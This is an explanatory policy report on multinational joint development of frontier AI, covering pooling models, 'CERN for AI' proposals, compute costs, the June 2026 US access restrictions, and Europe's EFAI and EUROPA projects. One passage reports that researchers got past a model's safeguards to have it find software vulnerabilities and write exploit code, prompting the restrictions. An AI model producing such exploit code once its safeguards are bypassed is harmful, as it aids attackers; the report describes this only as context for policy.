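# Joint development of frontier AI by companies and states, and its strategic effects

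## What counts as joint development of frontier AI?

Joint development of frontier AI means that several companies or governments build the most capable AI systems together, using shared inputs and with some shared claim on the result. Frontier AI is the set of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. This set changes as AI improves, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead refers to a fixed level of capability, the ability to do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do, though authors define that level differently. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that debates about advanced AI often lack clarity over such key terms. The choice of term matters for a joint project because a project to reach AGI could, at least in principle, end when it succeeds,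 whereas staying at the frontier requires paying for one new model after another.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. A single company developed each of these models, and joint development at the frontier has so far mostly been limited to proposals.

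### What goes into a frontier model and what comes out

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which are random at the start of training. The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, code and images, compares its prediction of each next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This stage, called pre-training, produces a broadly knowledgeable but unpolished model. In later stages, the developer gives the model tasks to practise on and rewards good answers, which turns it into a usable assistant or agent.

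All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers need it for many smaller experiments before the training run, for the training run, and then for serving customers. They also need data, researchers who can run this process without wasting months of chip time, and the capital to pay for everything in advance. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a world-class AI developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. CFG gave this figure while arguing for a European institute, and it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

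The inputs also work better in one place. In a separate submission, CFG attributed the breakthroughs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to combining massive computing infrastructure with dense clusters of elite researchers. It added that DeepSeek, the Chinese company known for training models cheaply, still needed infrastructure worth billions. If that is right, partners who each contribute a modest computing centre and a few dozen researchers will get less from them by leaving them where they are than by bringing them together.

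Joint development produces model weights, know-how and access to the model, and partners can share one of these without the others. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, alter it and remove its safeguards, and copying the weights costs almost nothing. Know-how is the knowledge of which methods work and, often as valuable, which ones failed. It resides in code, internal documents and people, who take it with them when they leave. Access is the right to use the model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights and can raise the price or end the service. A partner with access alone is therefore in much the same position as a customer. A partner with the weights can keep using the current model indefinitely, but only a partner with the know-how is well placed to build the next one.

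Weights also lose value quickly. The 2023 paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that costs €1 billion in compute to train today would cost €100 million in two years and €10 million in four. A state that joins a project for a copy of one model therefore gets something that outsiders will soon be able to make for much less. A claim on later models, and on the skills needed to make them, keeps its value longer.

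### Where joint development begins and ends

Joint development of frontier AI requires shared inputs and a shared claim on the result. Several kinds of cooperation that politicians mention alongside it lack one or both.

Shared safety testing comes closest to joint development without being an example of it. A government institute may examine a company's model before release to see, for example, whether it could help with biological weapons, and several governments may pool their methods and staff to do this. The testers get temporary access and produce a report, but they own no part of the model. The distinction seemed less clear in 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* listed Britain's planned Foundation Model Taskforce among the bodies that might come to conduct multilateral safety research or even develop frontier systems. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute,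 which tests other developers' models.

Common regulation is further from joint development. The EU's AI Act binds companies across all the member states to one set of rules, but no member state acquires a model through it. Buying access doesn't count either, however large the contract, because the customer only pays for a service and neither helps build the model nor acquires it. Shareholders are harder to classify. A company or sovereign fund that takes a stake in a developer supplies capital and has a claim on profits, but may have no right to the weights or the know-how. Such investment counts as joint development here only where it carries rights over the system itself.

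*International Institutions for Advanced AI* sorts what an international body might do into eight functions. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper rates each function against four aims. Developing frontier AI gets a "maybe" for spreading beneficial technology, ensuring safe development and managing geopolitical risk, and a "no" for harmonising regulation. Setting standards gets a "yes" for two of the aims. These ratings are judgements from 2023, made before anyone had tried most of the functions, but they show that joint development is one of several options and that its value is open to dispute.

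A later paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), lists the four main alternatives in its full title. An "IAEA for AI" would set standards and carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. An "NPT for AI" would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have nuclear weapons. The fourth option, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, is the only one in which the participants would build AI.

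The categories can be combined. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that offering countries a share in collectively developed AI could induce them to join a regulatory regime.

### From pooled computers to a legal monopoly

Joint development arrangements range from loose to tight, depending on how much the partners pool and how much freedom they keep to build AI on their own.

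Pooled compute is at the loose end of the scale. The participants open their computing centres to one another, or pay for new ones together, and each user trains and keeps its own models. One example is ICAIN, the International Computation and AI Network, which Switzerland launched. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI*, a summary of a conference session, describes it as a decentralised network for access to compute, data and talent, with social good as its aim. Pooled compute meets only half of the definition, because the participants share inputs but don't own a common result. It belongs on the scale because tighter projects usually need it first. Its usual weakness is small size, and CFG judged that EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing programme, has been too small to produce competitive advanced AI.

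Partners can go further and share pre-training while keeping separate products. They would split its cost, each take a copy of the resulting weights, and then finish, brand and sell their own competing versions. They would jointly own the unfinished model, and each would own whatever it added later. The best-known precedent is Sematech, an American consortium in which rival chipmakers shared manufacturing research while selling their own chips. The arrangement suits AI only as long as pre-training accounts for much of the cost and the later stages account for much of the commercial difference between products. If the later stages become more expensive than pre-training, the partners save less by sharing.

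In a common laboratory, the partners also share staff, who work on one research programme with one set of machines. Members may keep their own laboratories too. One example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Ownership can vary, since the laboratory can keep the weights and license them to members, give every member a copy, or publish them. Each choice attracts different partners. A company that has invested has little reason to welcome publication, while a small state with no AI industry may prefer it.

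Several states can develop frontier AI jointly by owning shares in one company. The states put in capital, the company holds the model weights and sells access, and the owners receive votes and income instead of copies of the model. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes such a design, "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international body that built the first global communications satellite network. Some owners may have little control, as in any company with a dominant shareholder. In Forethought's design, the United States would run the project from day to day and the other members would have a say over a small number of decisions.

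The tightest form of joint development is a single project with a legal monopoly. The partners move all their frontier work into one organisation, and the law forbids anyone else to train models above a set amount of compute. The usual example is MAGIC, a proposed multinational AGI consortium. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has described how such a system could work. All frontier training would take place in one facility, a separate agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of advanced chips. The project owns the result, and the partners give up the right to build a rival, which they keep under other arrangements.

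This last difference is larger than the steps before it, because a monopoly removes the other developers, whereas a common laboratory or a jointly owned company only adds one. Some proposals nevertheless treat the two as stages of one process. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* divides its allied partnership into five phases: agreeing on a pilot project, running the pilot, increasing investment in light of the results, absorbing the remaining projects, and finally making agreements with adversaries. Under such a plan, a government could join a modest laboratory and find some years later that it belongs to something close to a monopoly, so the terms of the first agreement matter more than its budget would suggest.

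### The many meanings of "CERN for AI"

Public debate rarely uses these distinctions, relying instead on the phrase "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested the idea at a Geneva summit in 2017, and by October 2023 he was linking it to AI safety and global governance. In July 2025 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) held a debate on what the phrase should mean. In its announcement, *CERN for AI* (2025), the GCSP asked whether the purpose was to train frontier models, develop socially useful applications or do fundamental research, including on safety. It also asked whether the body should be a central facility, a distributed network or a way of sharing funds. These options combine into nine possible institutions, and the membership of each could also vary.

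The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that took part in the debate, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. It found that the label refers to quite different things: a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project that builds frontier models.

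The European proposals alone cover much of this range. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has campaigned since 2018, in *CERN for AI* and elsewhere, for publicly owned computing infrastructure with research attached. In April 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a distributed institute to give academic researchers compute and data. Holger Hoos, a founder of CLAIRE, told Science|Business, a research policy news service, that he was "thrilled" to see the idea gain ground, but the recommendation was much narrower than the campaigners wanted. CFG wants a central institution that develops its own advanced models, and its *Building CERN for AI* gives the mission as building AI systems that people can trust. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* contrasts CFG's plan with the advisers' decentralised one.

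Writers outside the EU's institutions use the CERN comparison more broadly. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, has considered the CERN model as a way to address AI governance in a depoliticised setting. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the name for a merger of frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project, and the Future of Life Institute uses it for a facility where all frontier training would take place. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* compares a proposed safety research project to CERN. Its models for a body that would develop and distribute frontier AI are instead vaccine partnerships such as Gavi and the international atomic authority proposed after the Second World War.

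There is also disagreement about which projects deserve the name "CERN for AI". European AI researchers argued in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model. They relied on a list of attributes from the same laboratory confederation, now called Cairne: CERN rests on an international treaty, takes only public money, and is free from direct control by industry or any one nation. The confederation promotes its own "CERN for AI", so it is not a neutral judge, but its test is clear. EFAI fails it on funding alone, as does CFG's institute, which would be a public-private body.

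A proposal counts as joint development of frontier AI if it would train frontier models from shared inputs, whether or not it resembles CERN. CFG's institute, Brundage's merger and the Future of Life Institute's facility would all do this, so they count. The advisers' facility for academics and an international institute for safety testing do not count, whatever their supporters call them.

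## Why do countries behind the frontier want to pool their efforts?

Middle powers are the natural members of a joint project. These countries have economic or technical strength but cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. The usual examples are Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and the larger EU states. They have money, universities and industry, but their companies and ministries mostly use models trained by American and Chinese developers.

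*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for pooling. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative released the memo in November 2025, and its 29 authors include deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and CLAIRE co-founder Holger Hoos. They argue that a country without its own frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy its data, hold back the best capabilities, raise the price or end the service. If it avoids them, it falls behind in productivity, science and defence. Governments are more exposed than firms, because a firm can change supplier but citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on foreign AI.

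The memo compares four options: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national champion and joining a multinational partnership. Only the partnership scores well on all three criteria, which are competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the partnership, because its score is a forecast about an organisation that doesn't exist, while the other scores describe things countries already do.

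### The cost of training

The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so a small country pays little. Training costs the same whether ten million people or a billion will use the model, so a small country that wants its own has to pay the full amount. Partners can split that cost, with each still getting the whole model. Abecassis and colleagues project future costs from past growth rates of about 2.4-fold a year for the most expensive training run and 1.9-fold a year for the hardware of the largest computing cluster.

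| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Ten equal partners would pay about $660 million each for the 2028 run and $2 billion each for the cluster, which any of the larger middle powers could afford. The true cost would be higher, because the figures leave out salaries and a developer makes several large runs a year, along with many experiments that fail. The paper urges caution about its method and notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the paper's projection for that year.

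Existing hardware is a more serious constraint. According to the memo, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. In the data it uses for October 2025, the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other six G7 countries together have 79,000, about 7% of the American total. However, a joint project would compete only with the largest American developers, each of which has a fraction of that total. On this evidence, pooling could create one more serious developer, provided the members kept buying chips.

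### Where the researchers are

Developing frontier AI takes skilled researchers as well as money and chips. Abecassis and colleagues cite Meta, which appeared to struggle to reach the frontier despite abundant compute and data, in part because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. No middle power has that critical mass either, but they think a group of middle powers could assemble it. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar in October 2025, they count 87 who come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. They propose to "call home" many of these people with good salaries, frontier-scale computers and a mission that would appeal to researchers uneasy about corporate AI.

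The figure of 87 includes people such as a Canadian or French researcher who has spent fifteen years in California and has no plan to leave. It is also based on citations, which favor influential papers, many of them old, and are a poor guide to who can manage a large training run today. The count does show that the leading countries recruited much of their talent abroad, so a joint project would have some people to approach who were born or have family in the participating countries. It is unknown whether they would come, and a project would have to offer the computers before it could find out.

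### The access restrictions of June 2026

The danger that a supplier might cut off its foreign customers was mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when the US government cut them off for less than three weeks.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which worried officials in Washington. On 2 June the Trump administration issued an executive order that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described participation as voluntary. Anthropic had just extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026).

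On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its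 older models stayed available.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon work, agreed and told reporters that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis.

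OpenAI followed on 26 June, when it announced GPT-5.6 but limited it, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put the number of partners at roughly 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". OpenAI presented the limit as a request it had accepted, whereas Winter-Levy writes that the government barred the release, but the result was the same for a customer in Seoul or Berlin.

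The restrictions then ended in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, with a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It was still working with officials to extend Mythos 5 access to its other partners. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, as Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reported.

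The direct harm to foreign users was small. They lost access to the newest models for 19 days in one case and waited 13 days for it in the other, and they could still use slightly older models throughout. But the directive restricted access by nationality, so citizens of allied countries were cut off just as citizens of China or Russia were, within hours and without a stated reason. A hospital or power grid operator that had built its systems around Fable 5 would have had no time to prepare. The quick reversal is somewhat reassuring, since American companies lose revenue and influence when their government closes their foreign markets, and they are likely to resist.

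### Bargaining power and a say in the rules

A country with a usable model of its own is less vulnerable to a threat to withdraw access, even if that model is second best. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best American models are worth €100 billion a year to a group of countries and that their joint model would be worth €80 billion. A supplier threatening to withdraw access could then extract at most €20 billion a year in payments or concessions, compared with up to €100 billion if the countries had no fallback. This is the reasoning behind Abecassis and colleagues' claim that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence".

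But the group can already fall back on open models, which weakens the argument. If those are worth €75 billion, the joint model improves the group's position by only €5 billion a year, which may be less than the project costs. The bargaining case for pooling therefore depends on the joint model being much better than open models, or on open models becoming unavailable.

Countries behind the frontier also want influence over the rules, though this is the least tangible of their motives. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. After the June order, for example, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to important new models and began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing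 partners. It hoped this work would offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its release, but the commitments that followed the order were to the US government.

Abecassis and colleagues expect countries with a frontier model to become rule-makers, partly because they would have shown that another way of developing AI works. The EU has had some influence without such a model. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, accepts that access to the European market has changed how large US technology companies behave, but it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". A large market gives a government power over what companies sell there, but not over a model that the company or its government chooses not to sell.

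### Catching up without matching the leaders' spending

The Oxford memo's main technical proposal is that members share pre-training and leave the later stages and applications to their own companies. Members would also share the cost of data cleaning and expert labelling, since the most valuable data is privately generated and expensive. The memo calls for a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so that researchers work in the same place. Other computing centres could join some training runs over networks, though the memo acknowledges that concentrated compute performs somewhat better.

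The claim that the partners need not match American or Chinese spending, at least in the short term, is more contentious. It rests on three arguments. First, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier with less money through better design and a narrower focus. Second, the partnership would have no shareholders pressing it for quick profit or market share, so it could concentrate on general reasoning and reliability and leave products to others. Third, further progress may require new algorithms as much as bigger computers. If so, a project that backs several unusual research ideas could catch up with the leaders or even overtake them.

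This is in tension with another part of the memo, which argues that countries shouldn't simply copy the leaders from behind because frontier AI tends towards natural monopoly, with high fixed costs and growing revenue letting the leaders pull away. If so, a partnership that spends much less will also fall behind, unless it finds a cheaper method that the leaders don't quickly adopt. The memo's summary is more careful, saying that available compute could probably produce frontier models within a few years but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

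CFG's *Building CERN for AI* shares the Oxford memo's concern about dependence and its interest in trustworthy AI. It proposes a single European institution and is more specific about budget and location, whereas the Oxford memo proposes a wider group of countries and leaves the budget open. The Oxford memo cites DeepSeek as evidence that careful design can make up for a smaller budget, while CFG stresses how much DeepSeek's infrastructure still cost. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that partners can spend less than the leaders but would still need a large budget.

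### When pooling beats the alternatives

How much a joint model would be worth depends on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and Carnegie co-authors described four scenarios that combine fast or slow progress at the frontier with a large or small "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. They call the scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

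In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, in part because developers learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, the gap with China widens, and Washington has reason to ration access and the means to do it. Middle powers would want their own frontier model most in this world, but building one through a pooled project would also be hardest, since the project would start behind and the leaders would be using their own models to speed up their research. Winter-Levy thinks a more promising option for some middle powers is supply-chain leverage, meaning control of something the American AI industry needs. Europe's lithography machines and South Korea's high-bandwidth memory are strong candidates.

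Pooling is most likely to succeed when the premium is large and progress is slow. The partners would then have years to assemble chips and staff, each model would stay useful for longer, and free alternatives would not do the same job. The cost of entry would also rise more slowly than projected above. These conditions are narrow, but plausible if further gains come to depend on scarce know-how rather than ever larger computers.

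If frontier models are worth only slightly more than near-frontier ones, pooling brings little benefit whether AI progress is slow or fast. Brookings points out that near-frontier Chinese models are available at very low cost, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. If progress is slow, countries have time to adapt open models. If it is fast, a joint model may be out of date before members' firms have built anything on it, and whoever adopts new systems soonest has the advantage. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend adoption as the main strategy, arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

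The present gap is hard to place on this scale. The best downloadable model lags the frontier by three months, which suggests a small premium. But three months can be a large gap when progress is fast, so the premium may grow even if the lag stays the same.

Countries behind the frontier may also lose access to new open models. Abecassis and colleagues predicted in 2025 that security agencies would press developers to withhold open models once these became dangerous enough. By July 2026 Chinese authorities had met leading technology firms to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delay* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff report. If future releases were banned, countries would keep the copies they already hold, but those copies would soon be outdated. This risk is the best argument for paying for a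 joint model while good free ones exist, as insurance against losing access to new ones.

Countries could protect their access to frontier AI more cheaply than by building a model together. Forethought suggests that middle powers host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, use so much AI that cutting them off becomes expensive for the supplier, and buy shares in frontier companies. But all three measures bind the company more than its government, and the government was the one that acted in June. The economist Cristina Caffarra makes a broader objection in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), calling a plan to tie European industry to American frontier laboratories "a recipe for further capture". Caffarra also ridicules the belief that frontier models are the core of all value, and the case for a joint project depends on that belief.

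### Money, chips and the supporters' replies

The gap in spending has grown since the Oxford memo appeared. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. CFG's three-year estimate implies that its institute would spend about €10–12 billion a year, less than 2% of that sum. Brookings estimates that even a middle-power effort focused on robotics and industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funding instruments could plausibly provide tens of billions. It considers Europe rich enough to pay more but held back by politics. Changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimity, new sources of EU revenue need national ratification as well, and member states still compete over who will host the computers and whose national champion will lead.

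Chips are a harder problem because they bring back the dependence that the project is meant to end. The Oxford plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. Noetra, Japan's industrial AI project, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which will leave it exposed to US jurisdiction. Brookings lists ways Washington might respond to an independent effort, including licence conditions on advanced chips and tighter terms in cloud contracts. Washington can withhold the processors needed to train a substitute model, as well as American models themselves. Withholding processors would take longer to have an effect, because clusters already installed would keep running. That delay would make the participating countries more secure, but still far from independent.

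Middle powers could use their sales of equipment and memory chips to American firms as leverage. Winter-Levy, writing for Carnegie, regards supply-chain chokepoints as valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It suggests that governments instead point quietly to mutual dependence as a reason for restraint. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a supplier's importance can deter a cut-off even if the supplier makes no threats. Only the few countries with such industries have this leverage, so a country without them gains more from joining a group.

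Brookings therefore proposes a more limited form of pooling called "modular sovereignty". Countries would share major training runs, some model research, computing and testing, but keep national control over applications. They would use an American or Chinese open model wherever they could adapt one securely and cheaply, and concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who operates the AI and under which law. Chatham House describes four workable paths (specialise, align, share or hedge) and finds that none guarantees full sovereignty. It suggests that aligning with a superpower may be the most rational choice for a state that faces an acute security threat or has little technical capacity, even though such a state would have few alternatives if the superpower's priorities changed.

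Abecassis and colleagues, who support the larger project, answer these doubts about scale by arguing that the investment "is not all-or-nothing". A partnership that missed the frontier would still bring researchers home, build good datasets and leave governments better able to use AI. They also describe the investment as an option: if AI stalls, the members have spent modestly on coordination and own computers they can use for other purposes, and if AI transforms the economy, they have a place in it. This argument is sound for the first few billion euros, but it weakens as the commitment grows, because chips lose value within a few years and a large institution is hard to close. Abecassis and colleagues also concede that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the dependency and weakness that motivate their case, and a country could get most of the benefits of a near miss from a good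 national research programme.

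## What have governments and companies set up together so far?

By December 2026, most joint AI ventures shared computers or subsidised industrial uses of AI. Two European ventures aim to develop advanced AI itself: the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory that seven governments launched on 2 December 2026, and EUROPA, a consortium that won public computing time to train a large open model. Both have far fewer resources than a leading American developer.

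### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI with the European Commission at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris. The official release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes EFAI as an open, non-profit laboratory for research that would pay off too slowly for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. The founders also want it to keep researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

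EFAI's planned legal form is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a body through which at least three EU member states can run a digital project together. The Commission must approve each EDIC before it can exist. It has promised to speed this up, but the governments launched EFAI before its EDIC existed. They also have not yet agreed what each of them will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*. EFAI already has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

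EFAI appears to be a renamed and enlarged version of the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had meant to launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes that project similarly, as a public-private non-profit that would hand its successes to private investors. The plan may have been unsettled for a while. In July 2026, OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry in an AI policy database, still described a mechanism for coordinating research and investment, which is much looser than a laboratory.

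If the two are the same project, it launched at least eight months late. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, which multiplies it by about 2.3 in eight months. The Oxford memo's estimate of 2.4-fold a year gives a factor of 1.8. At either rate, a budget set in early 2026 would have covered about half as large a share of the cost by December as when it was set.

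The founders describe EFAI's work as "beyond large language models", the systems behind today's chatbots. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* gives more specific early priorities for the Frontier AI Initiative: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for robots and other machines, and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment changes. American and Chinese developers work on all of these too. The founders promise breakthroughs and start-ups, and EFAI could deliver both without training a model that rivals the best American ones. Telecompaper nevertheless describes EFAI as a joint laboratory for frontier models.

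EFAI's results should rest on "open science", which normally means publishing papers, data and code for others to check and reuse. It is unclear whether EFAI would also publish the weights of its strongest models. If it did, American and Chinese developers could use them too, but the members would still have a model that no foreign government could switch off. They lacked that protection in June 2026. Openness is harder to reconcile with security, because CFG wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive research, including work with both civilian and military uses, and warned that its results would attract spies and thieves.

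EFAI's most definite funding is private money, €800 million over five years committed by its founding partners. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. AI laboratories need the cloud services that Schwarz Digits sells and the chips that AMD sells, which may explain why the two companies would fund research that others can use freely. According to the Élysée release, the starting budget is more than €1 billion, so at least €200 million must come from elsewhere, presumably from public funds. The participating countries are also "planning" to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

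### What EFAI could train with its computing time

The computing time is probably worth more than the private money, if the governments deliver it. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 chips running without pause. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that training achieves 40% of this in practice. One year's allocation then provides

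100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Newer chips are more than twice as fast, so the same number of hours on those would give over 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The leading American companies rarely publish how much compute they used for a model, so the table below estimates it from cost. The estimates use the Oxford memo's projected costs for the most expensive training runs, $1.1 billion in 2026 and $2.8 billion in 2027, and assume a price of €2.50 (about $2.85) per GPU-hour. The table also includes a 100,000-chip gigafactory, a type of very large data centre the EU wants to build.

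| | GPU-hours | Operations | Years of EFAI's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI, one year | 100 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Leading training run, 2026 | 390 million | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
| Leading training run, 2027 | 980 million | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| Gigafactory of 100,000 chips, one year | 876 million | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 9 |

The figures for the training runs are rough. If a GPU-hour cost twice as much as assumed, the leading run of 2027 would take five years of EFAI's allocation instead of ten. But EFAI's position is worse than the table suggests, because it will also need computing time for experiments, and its hours may be spread over several national computing centres. A gigafactory could supply EFAI's annual allocation in six weeks, and Japan's Noetra plans a cluster with more than twice as many chips as EFAI's allocation could run continuously.

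At the same assumed price, the computing time is worth €250 million a year. Together with the private money, this gives EFAI about €410 million a year, or roughly 4% of what CFG thinks a world-class developer needs. CFG also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI's headline figure of €1 billion is spread over five years, so it falls short of that standard.

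A laboratory of this size can still use smaller models to test new methods, which EFAI's founders emphasise. EFAI's prospects of reaching the frontier therefore depend on whether the Oxford memo is right that better algorithms can make up for a smaller budget. Even if EFAI found such an algorithm, it would need far more compute to test the algorithm at the scale of the largest models.

### EUROPA, a shared open model

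EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, has a more concrete task than EFAI. In February 2026 the European Commission and the EuroHPC supercomputing programme opened a contest called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The Commission asked for a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks, according to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026). It chose EUROPA on 19 June. The model is to cover all 24 official EU languages, and anyone will be able to use it, according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

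This is joint development in the full sense, since the consortium will train one model on computers that many countries paid for, and all of them can use the result. The required size is less impressive than it sounds, because the new model needs to be only about an eighth larger than one Domyn already has. Heise Online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* puts Domyn's model at 355 billion parameters, though it also notes that models of this size have so far come almost exclusively from the United States and China. Size is also a poor guide to ability, which depends on the training data and the amount of training compute as well. The developers intend to use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters are used for each piece of text, so a model with a high parameter count may need fairly little compute to train.

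The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. EuroHPC would need about 457,000 chips, more than four gigafactories' worth, for that share to match EFAI's planned 11,400. Its capacity is far smaller, so EUROPA will have much less compute than EFAI. EUROPA could well beat foreign models in some of the smaller EU languages, where the large developers have less reason to invest, but with so little compute it is unlikely to match those models in general ability.

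### Gigafactories and other shared computers

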